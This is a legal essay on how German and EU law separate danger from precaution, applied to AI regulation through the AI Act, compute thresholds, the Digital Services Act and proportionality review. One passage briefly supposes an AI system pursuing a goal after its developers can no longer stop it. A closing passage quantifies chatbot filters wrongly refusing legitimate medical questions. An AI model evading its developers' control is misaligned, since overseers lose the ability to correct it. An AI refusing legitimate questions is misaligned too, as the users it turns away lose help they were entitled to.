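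A government also could not excuse itself by pointing out that the chatbot's developer is in California. In the climate order, the court held that a state that cannot solve a global problem alone still has a duty to act and must also seek international solutions. But the duty has limits abroad. JURIST's *Germany top court dismisses case challenging US use of air base* (2025) reports that the court recognised a general mandate to protect human rights in cases involving foreign countries, but set further conditions for relying on a concrete duty.

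Whether a threat legally counts as a danger affects whether the people at risk can sue. Huber explains that a statute against dangers normally gives the individuals it protects a right to sue if the authority fails to apply it, and that the authority may be obliged to act. According to the prevailing view, a statute that only provides for precaution serves the general public, so no individual can enforce it in the administrative courts. A patient could still complain to the Federal Constitutional Court, but would have to show that the state's protection was deficient enough to meet the standard set in the climate order.

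### Precaution in EU law

The EU has its own precautionary principle, which the European Commission explained in a February 2000 communication. Authorities may act when a scientific evaluation has identified possible harmful effects but cannot determine the risk with enough certainty. The measures should be proportionate, consistent with those for similar risks, and based on the likely benefits and costs of acting and not acting. Authorities should review the measures as scientists learn more, and may require producers to supply the missing evidence.

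The leading case concerned virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers added to feed to make animals grow faster. The EU banned this use because resistant bacteria might pass from animals to people and make related medicines useless, although its scientific committee on animal nutrition had found no immediate risk. Pfizer, which produced the antibiotic, argued among other things that the EU institutions had assessed the risk wrongly and misapplied the precautionary principle. According to UNEP's summary, the EU's Court of First Instance rejected all its claims. Another producer, Alpharma, lost a parallel case (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2002).

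According to the passages quoted in the article *Precautionary Principle*, the judgment did not require the institutions to prove conclusively that the risk was real or how serious it would be. But they could not adopt "a purely hypothetical approach to the risk", and had to assess how probable and how serious the harm was before they acted.

Experts disagreed about both the antibiotic and the dog breeds, but the EU could act because its law allowed precautionary measures, whereas Lower Saxony's police act allowed measures only against dangers. Before commissioning more research, a regulator who wants to act on incomplete evidence about AI therefore needs to check whether the wording of the statute allows precaution.

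The precautionary principle can also be grounds for challenging an authority that permits too much. Leonelli's *Judicial Review of Compliance with the Precautionary Principle from Paraquat to Blaise* treats it as a limit on the broad discretion of the EU institutions. In 2007 the Court of First Instance annulled the EU's approval of the weedkiller paraquat.

The duty to review measures is especially important for AI. Klaus (2025), in *Digitales Risiko*, a German dissertation on risk-based regulation, observes that the later mass use of chatbots was apparently not foreseeable when the Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. He writes that the act would have been out of date when it entered into force in 2024 if legislators had not added rules on general-purpose AI during the negotiations.

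### Three kinds of harm from AI

*Kritikalität von KI-Systemen in ihren jeweiligen Anwendungskontexten*, a white paper by Heesen, Müller-Quade and Wrobel on the Commission's proposal, recommends regulating AI under the precautionary principle instead of the rules for averting dangers. Learning systems are complex and some keep changing in use, so harm is hard to foresee, and people who suffer it often lack the skills and resources to obtain redress. The approach is sensible in general, but some harms from AI are already documented well enough to meet the stricter test for averting dangers.

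Criminal misuse is the clearest example. By 2026 criminals had used AI to imitate the voices of relatives, write convincing fraudulent messages and break into computer systems. These crimes harm the property of identifiable people, and sometimes their health or liberty. Investigators can often reconstruct what the offender did, so the mechanism is not speculative. The law of danger covers conduct as well as things, so it can apply even though the harm requires a human decision, as many of the dog attacks did.

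Not every capable model is an abstract danger, so the regulator has to tie the harm to a feature. Suppose testers ask a system to break into a replica of a hospital's network, and it usually succeeds without checking who they are or whether the hospital has agreed. These results, together with records of real attacks of this kind, would support a finding that systems with this ability and without effective safeguards are abstractly dangerous. A system that refuses, or that works only for verified security firms, belongs to a different type. The case for this finding is weaker if criminals could do the same damage just as easily with ordinary software, because the AI then adds little to the danger.

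A rare catastrophe is different because there may be no past cases. An AI system might help a small group make a pathogen that causes a pandemic, or pursue a goal after its developers can no longer stop it. Nobody can calculate how often systems of this type cause such a disaster because, in the terms of Poscher's analysis of probability, the class of events is too new or too small. Under the dog judgments, the severity of the harm cannot make up for this lack of data, so an authority with only police powers could not regulate the whole class of advanced models because of this risk.

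For precaution, the CERN test is whether the possibility of harm is comprehensible and whether experts take it seriously. AI catastrophe passes more easily than the black holes did, because some of the researchers who build the most advanced systems warn about it, and because there is no equivalent of the cosmic rays, which have caused similar collisions for billions of years without harm. A warning still has to describe how the harm would come about. "AI will destroy us somehow" is not much better than the complaint from Zurich, but specialists can examine the claim that a model gives a person without training the steps they could not work out alone.

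If the court applied its words literally, the state would have to take suitable precautions against private developers, and could not itself help build a system whose catastrophic failure nobody had practically excluded. The judges would probably not go so far. They wrote those words in a case they declined to hear, about a risk that nearly all physicists dismissed, and they left the assessment of disputed science to the government. The classification can also change for a particular ability. If careful trials showed that a model reliably guided laypeople through producing a deadly pathogen, a regulator would have facts about the type and could apply the sliding scale without waiting for an epidemic.

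Diffuse social harms are the hardest to classify. People who confide in chatbots instead of friends may become lonelier. Users may also lose skills they no longer practise, or gradually adopt the opinions of a system that millions of others use. Each effect on a single person may be small, and researchers struggle to separate it from other changes in people's lives. Some users, for instance, may have been lonely before they turned to a chatbot.

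Small, widespread effects can still justify state action. Climate change is the sum of countless emissions, none of which harms anyone noticeably, and the court found that the state has a duty to protect people from it. But in that case scientists understood the mechanism and could measure its effects on life, health and property. It is often unclear whether the law protects the interests that diffuse AI harms affect. Huber notes that the concept of danger covers only goods that already exist, so the police cannot use it to pursue political goals such as welfare or culture. A livelier public debate is probably such a goal.

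On the evidence available in 2026, most of these harms could therefore justify only precaution, mainly in milder forms such as giving researchers access to data or requiring companies to monitor the effects. Heesen and colleagues suggest deciding how much further to go by asking how much choice people have, as well as how badly the system could hurt them. An adult who can close the app needs less protection than a child whose school requires it. Some harms are also less diffuse than they look. A hiring system that rejects women more often than equally qualified men affects a recognised interest, equal treatment, and testers can measure the difference. That can be an abstract danger even if no applicant finds out why she was rejected.

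### Does prevention have a stopping point?

Liberal critics of the preventive state object that risk, unlike danger, has no end point. Once the police have opened a suspicious suitcase at an airport and found only shampoo, they can no longer clear the terminal. But a risk can always be reduced further, so there is always a reason for another measure. Huber's account of modern licensing supports this worry. Businesses need permission even if nobody has shown that they endanger anyone, authorities can reopen the permission later, and courts only partly review the experts' forecasts. In his view, such licences begin to resemble bans with exemptions.

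State action is supposed to stop at residual risk, and it did in the CERN case, where the state could let the experiments continue although a frightened citizen wanted certainty. The state must also name a threat to a real interest. In 1958 the Federal Constitutional Court saw no imminent danger to public health if more pharmacies opened in Bavaria, so it struck down a Bavarian law that restricted their number to keep the existing ones profitable.

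Even with these limits, the threshold can move. After the nuclear accident at Fukushima in 2011, Germany's parliament set a closing date for every German reactor. According to Kersten, the government's ethics commission had found that people now perceived the risks of nuclear power differently, though the risks themselves had not changed. One can defend this as learning, since the accident showed that even a technologically advanced country could fail to prevent or contain such a disaster. The phase-out also shows that a company's residual risk can become unacceptable even if it complies with every rule. Kersten asks why, if the risk was intolerable, the last reactors were to run until the end of 2022.

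The Federal Constitutional Court (2016) held that the amendment was unreasonable insofar as it kept two of the companies from using up substantial parts of the electricity volumes allotted to them in 2002. Parliament was free to change its mind about the risk, but it could not leave the companies with all the costs of the change.

The liberal objection is therefore too strong if it means that precaution has no limits, but it is correct that politics sets most of those limits. The objection is especially strong against rules on diffuse social harm. Books, teachers and friends also change people's opinions, and a state that could restrict chatbots merely because they might do so would have a reason to supervise almost any conversation. The objection is weaker against rules on models that can help make a pathogen, because the feared event is specific and developers can, at least in principle,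 show that they have prevented it.

### The cost of caution

Another objection is that precautionary regulators overlook the risks of doing without a technology. Heesen and colleagues expect AI to improve diagnoses and treatments. If a regulator keeps a medical chatbot off the market for two years, patients with no access to a doctor may die of conditions the chatbot would have recognised. Supporters of nuclear power made a similar argument in 2011, when they warned that phasing it out would make Germany's energy supply less secure while the country kept importing nuclear electricity from its neighbours.

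The objection has a good answer in law, because nothing in the precautionary principle obliges a regulator to assume that the world without a chatbot is safe. The Commission's communication expressly requires authorities to examine the costs of both action and inaction, and Huber points out that authorities weigh a medicine's benefits against its risks when licensing it.

In practice, a patient who follows a chatbot's fatal advice can be identified, and the family may sue, but nobody knows which patients a delayed chatbot would have saved, and no official has to explain their deaths. The courts' usual light review does little to correct this imbalance. For apocalyptic harm, the CERN standard includes no balancing of risks against benefits, and it is hard to see what benefit could outweigh a catastrophe that science cannot practically exclude.

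There is a case for treating overly strict and overly lax regulation differently when only one of the errors is irreversible. A regulator who wrongly withholds a model can release it next year, but nobody can recall a pathogen. This argument supports firm limits on a few abilities, but it is much weaker for ordinary medical chatbots, because the deaths of patients during a delay are irreversible too. For these chatbots, a regulator should estimate the deaths from both release and delay, and could begin with a limited release in a few clinics to collect evidence that a complete ban would make unavailable.

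## How do current AI laws divide abstract from concrete danger?

Most of the EU's AI Act covers types of AI system, whether or not any of them has harmed anyone. A few articles deal with particular systems that have caused harm or seem likely to. Calling these the abstract and concrete sides of the Act is an interpretation, since the Act itself uses the term "risk" and its drafters modelled it on EU product safety law, not German police law. But the distinction helps explain who has to act and when.

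The AI Act, formally the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), sorts AI roughly into four groups. It bans some practices, such as certain kinds of social scoring. It permits high-risk systems if companies meet strict requirements. Some other systems must be transparent, for instance by letting people know they are talking to a chatbot, and the rest are largely unrestricted. Separate rules cover general-purpose AI models, which can perform many tasks and which companies build into many products. Most duties fall on the provider, the company that puts a system or model on the market. The deployer, such as an employer who uses the system, has fewer. In July 2026 the EU changed parts of the Act and postponed others through the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI.

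### Sorting systems by their purpose

Article 3 of the EU AI Act defines risk by probability and severity, the same two factors used in the German sliding scale, but sets no threshold at which a risk becomes too great. Legislators mostly made that judgment themselves by naming the uses they considered risky enough to regulate.

A system is high-risk in two situations. The first is when EU law already requires an outside body to assess a product, as with many medical devices, and the system is either that product or part of its safety equipment. The second is when the system's use appears in Annex III, which covers eight areas, including critical infrastructure, education, employment, policing and the courts. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), which are not binding, the decisive feature is the system's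 intended purpose, meaning the use that the provider describes in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. If a provider advertises a system for hiring but excludes that use in its terms of service, or presents the system as suitable for almost anything, hiring still counts as one of its purposes.

In the terms of Poscher's analysis of probability, a system's intended purpose is the typical feature that defines its class. The provider has to classify the system before selling it, so nobody needs to show that it has hurt anyone. Human supervision does not change the class either, because having a person check the results does not change the system's intended purpose.

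The EU AI Act's use of intended purpose to classify systems is odd from the viewpoint of danger law. Under police law, a thing's danger depends on what it typically leads to, and its maker's intentions matter little. A chatbot sold as a medical device that needs an outside assessment is high-risk. A general chatbot may run on the same model, make the same mistakes about heart drugs and put patients in equal danger, but it will probably not be high-risk because Annex III does not list medical advice. One advantage of the EU's choice is that a provider knows its product's purpose before the first sale, when its typical effects may still be unknown.

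Because the listed uses are broad, Article 6(3) exempts systems that play only a minor part in a decision. A provider can rely on the exemption if its system does one of four things:

- It performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already finished.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it.
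- It prepares for an assessment that somebody else will make.

According to the European Commission, meeting one of these conditions is enough for the exemption. There is no separate test of whether the system is dangerous, and it can qualify even if some risk remains. The provider decides whether its own system qualifies, but must document its reasoning and register the system in an EU database. The exemption never covers systems that profile people, which means using personal data to evaluate their performance, reliability or other personal traits.

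The exemption therefore also works by type. A company that proved its ranking software never discriminated would still be selling a high-risk system, much as owners in Lower Saxony could not clear their own dogs. But the Act's crude classification is easier to accept because its consequences are milder. Lower Saxony forbade private owners to keep certain breeds, while the Act lets a provider sell a high-risk system that it has tested, documented and designed for human supervision.

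### A hiring system before and after harm

Suppose a company sells software that reads job applications, scores them and shows recruiters the best five. The recruiters may look further down the list or ignore it. The European Commission uses almost the same example and treats such software as high-risk because its scores are a main basis for the recruiters' decisions. The Commission says recruitment is covered because hiring is the main way into the labour market and employers have far more power and information than applicants.

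Some other recruitment software is not classed as high-risk. Programs that schedule interviews or check a lawyer's membership number against the bar's register are exempt. A program that writes job descriptions is exempt if a recruiter has specified the qualifications, but high-risk if it works them out itself. Software that ranks vacancies is outside the high-risk list when a jobseeker uses it privately. It is on the list when an employment agency uses it to decide which vacancies to show, even if the technique is identical, because the agency controls the jobseeker's chances.

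Once the high-risk duties apply, Article 9 will require the provider to manage risks throughout the system's life. The provider must identify the foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and estimate them for both normal use and foreseeable misuse. It must then design the system to remove or reduce those risks as far as technically feasible, control those it cannot remove, and give deployers the information they need. The remaining risk must be acceptable, and the provider must test the system against measures and thresholds chosen beforehand.

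The provider might discover that its software marks down applicants who have taken a career break, which affects more women than men. It changes the software and retests it, and now 48 women reach the top five for every 50 equally qualified men. The Act does not specify whether that is acceptable, whereas German nuclear law allows a residual risk only once an accident is practically ruled out. Under Article 9 the provider decides first, and for hiring systems no outside body has to check that decision before the software goes on sale.

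The Act deals with danger more concretely once something goes wrong. Article 73 requires the provider of a high-risk system to report serious incidents. These include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and breaches of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, such as unlawful discrimination against an applicant. The provider must normally report within 15 days of learning of the incident, or within ten if someone has died. The report goes to the national authority that supervises the market. If the same company or group also developed the general-purpose model behind the software, the report goes under the Omnibus to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises such models.

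The report comes too late for the applicant, but it can alert the authority to a danger for others. Reporting also depends on someone noticing the discrimination, which is rarely visible in a single rejection. A duty that arises from a single case may therefore depend on statistics about the whole system.

Under Article 79, an authority that has good reason to think an AI system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights must examine whether it complies with the Act, even without a report. If the system does not comply, the authority orders the provider or deployer to correct it, withdraw it from the market or recall it. Article 82 covers high-risk systems that comply with the Act but still present a risk. Suppose hiring software passed every test on applicants who trained in the EU, and a hospital now uses it to recruit nurses who mostly trained elsewhere. The software misreads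 their certificates and ranks them last. The authority can require the provider to fix the problem even though the provider has followed every rule. The unusual applicants make this use of the software more dangerous than hiring software is in general.

These powers are only partly concrete in the German sense. The authority looks at one product, but thousands of employers may use it, and nobody can predict which applicant it will treat unfairly next, or when. Strictly speaking, the authority issues an individual order against an abstract danger. Neither article is designed to stop a single rejection, so an applicant who wants to contest one has to rely on equality law and can use the right in Article 86 to an explanation of certain decisions based on a high-risk system.

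### Computing power as a warning sign

General-purpose models have no particular purpose, so Article 51 of the EU AI Act classifies them by capability. A model belongs to the stricter category, models "with systemic risk", if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Systemic risk means, roughly, the risk of large-scale harm to health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole that can spread through the products built on a model. Because these capabilities are hard to measure, the Act presumes a model has them once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (elementary calculations) in total.

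*Regulating Uncertainty* (Carey, 2025) cites an estimate that about 25 models had crossed this line by 2025, all from private companies. A provider can try to convince the Commission that its model is an exception. The Commission can move the line, and it can also add a model below the line to the category, for example because many businesses use that model.

Carey's doubts about computing power resemble the Federal Administrative Court's doubts about dog breeds. A smaller model may be dangerous if someone builds it into critical infrastructure, while a larger one may pose no systemic risk. Developers can also let a model compute more when it answers a question, which can make it more capable without adding to the computing power used in training. Because the Act compares each model with the most advanced ones, the standard shifts whenever a better model appears.

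The threshold is easier to defend as a sign of suspected danger than as proof of abstract danger. A provider whose model crosses it must evaluate the model, partly by having testers try to make it misbehave. These evaluations are the nearest equivalent of the temperament tests that the court might have accepted for dogs. Passing would have freed a dog from further restrictions, but a model that performs well usually stays in the category. Its provider therefore still has precautionary duties to assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and tampering.

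Carey also finds a gap between the rules for models and those for the products built on them. A product that runs on a closely supervised model faces mainly transparency duties unless its use is on the high-risk list. The general chatbot that answers questions about heart drugs could fall into this gap. The model's developer would have to consider large-scale harm to public health, but the company running the chatbot might have no duty under the Act to find out how often it recommends a fatal dose.

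### A ban that depends on safeguards

The Omnibus added two bans that come closer than anything else in the Act to judging a system by its safeguards. They cover AI that produces realistic sexual images, videos or audio of identifiable people without their consent, and AI that produces child sexual abuse material. A provider violates them if it intends its system to produce such material. It also violates them if the system both is designed in a way that makes such material a foreseeable and reproducible result, which users can obtain without significant technical changes, and lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to reliably prevent it and to correct misuse that comes to light.

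A single one-off image would therefore not be enough, because an inspector has to show that the system can produce such images repeatedly. A system that is technically able to make them stays lawful if its safeguards are adequate. The Omnibus's examples of safeguards include cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering requests and results, and detecting abuse. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such material or make it sufficiently unlikely. The law will require more once better filters become available, without an amendment, as with the reference to scientific knowledge in the Kalkar case.

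Users violate the ban only if they use a system for the purpose of making such material, so generating an image by accident is not a violation. The ban therefore holds providers responsible for the abstract danger of a system's design, but users only for their particular acts.

The text doesn't specify how reliable the safeguards must be. If an image generator refuses 999 of every 1,000 attempts to undress a real person, a million attempts still produce 1,000 images, each of which may harm someone. Regulators and courts will have to decide whether this counts as reliable prevention and whether any provider could reasonably have done better.

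### What applies in December 2026

The Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules because technical standards were late and many member states had not set up the necessary authorities in time. The rest of the timetable mostly stayed the same.

| Rules | Apply from |
|---|---|
| The original bans | 2 February 2025 |
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025, or 2 August 2027 for models already on the market by then |
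| Transparency duties, and powers over systems that present a risk | 2 August 2026 |
| The two new bans, and the marking of AI-generated content by systems that were on the market before August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk rules for the uses listed in Annex III, including hiring | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk rules for products and their safety components | 2 August 2028 |

The law firm Cobalt reminds companies that the delay did not affect the transparency duties. The effect on authorities is less obvious. The EU did not postpone Articles 73 and 82, but they apply to high-risk systems, and it did postpone the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. On a natural reading, neither article will have much effect until December 2027. Article 79 is not limited to high-risk systems, so an authority could already examine the hiring software, but it could hold the provider only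 to the parts of the Act that already apply. If the provider claimed that the software could read applicants' emotions from a video interview, for example, the software would probably violate one of the original bans. General equality and data protection law also applies.

Some hiring systems may avoid the high-risk rules for much longer. A provider that sells the first copy of its software before 2 December 2027 can keep selling the same version without meeting the rules until it significantly changes the design. Only systems intended for public authorities must comply by a final deadline, 2 August 2030. The exception spares companies from rebuilding finished products, but it gives them a reason to keep an old design even if a better one would discriminate less.

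### Illegal posts and systemic risks

The EU's Digital Services Act of 2022, which regulates online platforms, separates single items from the system more clearly. If a user reports an illegal post, the platform must deal with the report, and it may become liable if it knows about the post and leaves it up. Courts and authorities can order the platform to act against a specific item. The platform has no general duty to search everything users write.

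Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU have further duties. Under Article 34, they must assess the systemic risks from their design and use at least once a year. These risks include the spread of illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections, public health and children. Article 35 requires them to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against these risks, such as changing how they recommend posts. Under Article 37, they must also pay for an independent audit every year.

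These duties can apply even if every post is lawful. A post that praises extreme dieting may break no law, but a platform that shows a fourteen-year-old two hundred such posts in a week may do serious harm, and removing any one of them would change little. The division does not quite match the German one between concrete and abstract danger, because an illegal post may endanger nobody, and by the time someone reports a harmful one, the damage is often done. Systemic risks also include diffuse social effects that would be hard to prove as an abstract danger. As Carey points out, the Digital Services Act does not define "systemic risk", so these duties are better understood as a fairly mild form of precaution that requires platforms to assess risks and respond to them.

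The Omnibus connects the AI Act with the Digital Services Act. If an AI system is part of a very large platform or search engine, or counts as one itself, its assessment starts with the risk assessment, countermeasures and audit under the Digital Services Act. The AI Office can still investigate violations of the AI Act afterwards. Software that decides which users of a large social network see a job advertisement may fall under both laws, because targeted job advertising is on the AI Act's high-risk list.

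### Voluntary commitments in the United States

In the United States, the federal government has relied partly on promises by companies. Reuters (December 2026), in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later, so the companies have to choose their auditors before anyone has settled what those auditors will check. The dates implement the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that companies signed with President Trump in September. (The administration calls all AI "super intelligence", as the law firm Arnold & Porter explained in November 2026 in *What's In A Name?*.)

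These voluntary commitments also apply before any particular harm occurs, but they concern how a company organises itself. The AI Act instead bases its duties on a system's use, such as hiring, or on a model's capabilities, and the Digital Services Act bases them on a platform's size. One advantage of the organisational approach is that a good safety team may notice dangers that no legislator has listed. But a voluntary commitment gives an authority no power to order a system off the market, and a company can withdraw from it, whereas a large platform that refused its yearly audit under the Digital Services Act would be breaking the law.

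### Evidence or politics?

Critics doubt that the AI Act's categories reflect how dangerous systems are. In *Forget the Facts, Aim for the Rights!*, Grozdanovski and De Cooman (2023) examined how the Commission prepared its 2021 proposal. EU rules on health and the environment usually respond to physical harm that scientists can measure, whereas the proposal dealt mainly with violations of fundamental rights, which are hard to quantify. The Commission collected evidence through public consultations, but Grozdanovski and De Cooman conclude that it disregarded this evidence on several important points, including whether to have one law for all sectors or separate rules for each. They find that the EU's values and existing laws guided the drafters more than this evidence did. The study appeared before the Act was final, so it does not cover evidence that legislators considered later.

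Following Ebers and Kusche, Carey argues that the Act's reliance on risk makes it seem arbitrary. He thinks the term "systemic risk" mostly stands in for uncertainty about what the models will do, and that it leaves much of the decision to the companies, which also helped to draft the code of practice for such models. He compares this with EU fishing rules that prescribed the mesh size of nets so that small fish could escape. Those rules made binding a scientific assumption that it was better to catch the large fish. Experts later questioned this, because large fish were the most likely to produce large offspring.

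The Act's procedure for changing the high-risk list could preserve early mistakes. Under Article 7, the Commission may add a use only if it is at least as risky as those already listed. The Commission therefore judges every addition against the original list, which legislators did not have to put through the same test. The Commission must also consider benefits when it changes the list, but a provider cannot exempt its system by showing that it does more good than harm.

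The main argument for a list is certainty, because a company can find out before it invests whether its product will be high-risk, and the answer is the same in every member state. The European Commission adds that a closed list keeps most systems out of the high-risk category, even in sensitive areas such as employment. If each authority had to measure the danger of each system, many authorities would have too little data, and two might classify the same software differently. The choice was political, but that is not a defect in itself, since the dog judgments of 2002 also left parliament to decide questions that science had not settled.

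The rules provide less certainty than they seem to. The Commission's draft takes nearly 150 pages to explain Annex III, and many of its examples depend on whether a system "materially" influences a decision, which lawyers can dispute. The draft appeared in May 2026, less than three months before the high-risk rules were originally due to apply. The computing threshold is clearer, because a developer can calculate the number fairly precisely, but that number is little help in predicting which harm to expect.

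The critics are probably right about how the categories came about. Their origin would matter less if the EU corrected the categories as evidence arrived, and the Act does require a yearly review of the high-risk list. Testers can supply such evidence for hiring. Incident reports would also help, but providers of hiring software will not have to send any before December 2027, so they will not be available for the first reviews.

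## How do courts test whether a preventive rule is proportionate?

A rule for a whole type of AI system will burden some providers whose systems would never have harmed anyone. German and EU courts accept such a rule only if it is proportionate, meaning it has a legitimate aim and is suitable, necessary and balanced. Huber traces this principle in German constitutional law to the 1958 judgment on Bavarian pharmacies. Article 52 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights also requires any restriction of a right to have a basis in law and to leave the essence of the right intact.

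### One rule and four steps

Suppose a parliament requires anyone offering a chatbot to the public to show first that its safeguards work. Protecting patients from fatal advice is a legitimate aim, but the pharmacy judgment shows that protecting established companies from competitors is not. A court might therefore examine a testing rule more closely if large developers had lobbied for it because smaller rivals could not afford the tests.

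A suitable rule has to help, but it doesn't have to solve the whole problem. The rule is suitable if it makes the chatbots that most patients use safer, even though some people will download a model and run it at home without safeguards. It would be unsuitable if the tests couldn't show whether a safeguard works, because providers would then be paying for tests that don't make patients safer.

The rule is necessary if no milder measure would work equally well. Parliament could require a warning label, but users may ignore it. It could rely on compensation claims, but these come only after someone has been harmed. A limited release to a few thousand users is a stronger alternative, since it exposes few people and may produce better evidence than a laboratory test. The state would have to explain why a limited release isn't enough, for example because a chatbot that helps someone make a pathogen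 can do its damage in a single conversation.

Finally, the court weighs the rule's burden against its benefit. Six months of testing may be reasonable for a chatbot that millions of people ask about medicines, but the same tests would cost a great deal and prevent almost no harm for a student's chatbot that recommends films to 300 people. A rule that covers every public chatbot is most likely to fail at this step. Parliament could protect it by exempting harmless services or requiring less testing for lower-risk ones.

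### Reviewing a forecast

Suitability, necessity and balance all depend on how much harm would occur with and without the rule. A judge reviewing an order against one chatbot can read what it told its users, but reviewing the general rule means considering chatbots that nobody has built yet. It is also hard to recognise when the rule works, because providers will cite the low number of people harmed as evidence that the rule was unnecessary. A careful provider, in turn, cannot easily prove that its own chatbot would have been harmless without the tests.

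German courts ask whether the state prepared its forecast diligently, not whether it came true, as they do with police orders. According to Huber, a mistake about the facts, the state of the art or general experience invalidates the forecast and makes any measure or statute based on it unlawful. Courts could therefore strike down the testing rule if parliament had relied on a study that confused two chatbots, but the rule would survive, at least for a while, if parliament had relied on sound studies that later research overturned.

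Courts can sometimes use better information than the legislature had because they rule later, according to Lex-Atlas, a project on the law of the pandemic. They lose this advantage when they rule quickly, as the Federal Constitutional Court did on the "emergency brake", a federal law of April 2021 that imposed curfews and limits on private contacts. The court rejected the constitutional complaints against these measures (*Unsuccessful constitutional complaints regarding curfews and contact restrictions*, 2021). The civil rights group GFF, which had supported one of the complaints, observed that the judges stressed parliament's wide latitude at almost every point of their analysis.

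The Federal Constitutional Court (2021) limited this latitude in the same order, holding that a state may consider extensive curfews only in situations of extreme danger. In a parallel order on school closures, the Federal Constitutional Court (2021) applied all four steps of the proportionality test and, in the balancing step, also considered what the state was doing to gather new data. A state that asks for latitude because it knows too little may therefore have to show that it is trying to learn more.

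The Federal Constitutional Court has also rejected preventive rules. *§ 50 Abs 2 TAMG partiell verfassungswidrig und nichtig* (2022) struck down part of a rule that allowed only vets to give animals non-prescription homeopathic remedies made for humans, because it violated the rights of animal naturopaths and animal owners. The court may have treated this rule differently from the pandemic curfews because mild remedies threaten far less harm than a pandemic. A provider of a film chatbot would want to cite this case against a testing requirement, while the state would cite the curfew ruling to defend tests for medical chatbots.

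Who made the forecast also matters. Lower Saxony's dog ordinance failed in 2002 because the executive had only a suspicion. In 2004 the Federal Constitutional Court reviewed a federal statute on dangerous dogs. According to the Bavarian Constitutional Court, the federal court held that a legislature may take precautions to protect life and health if there are sufficient indications that certain breeds are dangerous. As Haupt recounts in *Who Let the Dangerous Dogs Out?*, the federal court did strike down parts of the statute, but partly because the federal parliament had no power to regulate the matter.

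Germany's Federal Constitutional Court gives parliament this leeway but expects it to keep monitoring the danger, as in the Kalkar case. If a risk proves greater than expected, parliament must amend the law, a duty German lawyers call *Nachbesserungspflicht*. Proportionality implies a similar duty when a risk proves smaller. If years of records showed that untested chatbots gave no worse advice than tested ones, the burden on providers would no longer be justified. But such records would be hard to obtain, because the testing rule would keep untested chatbots off the market. Parliament could therefore give the rule an expiry date and compare results with countries that have no such rule.

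### The EU's lighter standard

EU courts check forecasts less closely when a law mainly affects business. In 2023 the European Commission classified Amazon's online shop as a very large platform under the Digital Services Act. Amazon did not dispute that it had more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, but argued that shops do not create systemic risks. The EU's General Court dismissed the challenge in *Amazon EU Sàrl v European Commission* (2025).

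The judges agreed that the duties for such platforms interfere with the freedom to conduct a business, since they may be expensive, affect how a company organises its work and require complex technical solutions. But the legislature has broad discretion when it makes political, economic and social choices and has to assess complex facts, so a court can overturn such a measure only if it is "manifestly inappropriate" for its aim. The judges found no manifest error in the forecast that large shops may cause systemic risks. Amazon's own ban on political, discriminatory and misleading advertisements counted against it, because the ban suggested that people might try to place them.

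Amazon also proposed milder rules, such as examining each platform's effects instead of counting its users. The judges replied that individual examinations would take longer and cost the Commission more. They also held that the existence of a less restrictive option does not by itself prove a violation of the freedom to conduct a business. Proving that the Commission had underestimated the costs to companies would not have been enough either, because its impact assessment did not bind the legislature.

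Under this standard, a provider would therefore struggle to challenge the testing rule by arguing that a limited release would protect patients equally well. It would have a better chance in Germany, where necessity remains a separate step, although parliament's latitude would count against it there too. EU judges still expect a scientific risk assessment before precautionary measures, as in the virginiamycin case, but the Amazon standard gives companies little protection against a forecast that is merely poor.

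The judgment may not be final. Tar (2026), in *Amazon appeals EU court ruling upholding most stringent digital law obligations*, reported Amazon's appeal in February. The Commission also appealed, arguing that the judges should not have let Amazon challenge certain provisions of the act in this case, according to MLex's *Amazon ruling over Digital Services Act obligations challenged by EU Commission* (2026).

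### Safeguards that block lawful content

EU judges are more demanding when a rule affects what people can say or read. Under Article 17 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive, platforms are liable if their users upload protected works without permission. They can avoid liability by making best efforts to obtain a licence and to block works that rightholders have identified. In *Poland v European Parliament and Council* (2022), Poland asked the Court of Justice of the European Union to annul the duty to prevent such uploads.

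The Court found that platforms with many uploads could fulfil this duty only by filtering them automatically before publication. At the hearing, neither the EU institutions nor the states supporting them could name an alternative. Such filtering restricts users' freedom of expression and information. Although private companies run the filters, the Court attributed the restriction to the EU legislature because it followed directly from the liability rule. By the same reasoning, a state that requires effective safeguards for chatbots would be responsible for the resulting refusals, even if each provider chose its own filter.

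Poland preferred a milder system in which platforms would remove works after a complaint but would not have to keep them from appearing. The Court answered that this would protect copyright less effectively. It upheld the directive because of the protections for users that came with the duty:

- Platforms may not block lawful uploads, and users may quote, criticise and parody protected works.
- Platforms have to act only when rightholders give them the relevant information, and they have no general duty to monitor everything.
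- Users can complain about a wrongful block, a person must review the complaint, and they can also go to court.
- The Commission must discuss good practice with platforms, rightholders and users' organisations, and issue guidance.

The Court reiterated that a filter that might not adequately distinguish lawful from unlawful content would violate freedom of expression. Read strictly, the directive requires platforms only to do their best to block unlawful uploads, but to guarantee that lawful ones are not blocked. No filter can meet that guarantee, and a complaints procedure would be pointless if the Court expected filters to be perfect. The more sensible reading is that the law must aim for no wrongful blocks and correct those that occur.

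Chatbots raise the same problem. A nurse who asks what dose of a sedative is fatal probably wants to avoid giving it, but a cautious filter may block the answer. The medical chatbot described earlier answers a million questions a day and would give 5,000 harmful answers without a filter. If a filter stops 4,500 of them but also blocks two per cent of the harmless answers, it leaves about 19,900 legitimate questions unanswered each day, more than four for every harmful answer it stops. Some of those users may then turn to worse sources of advice.

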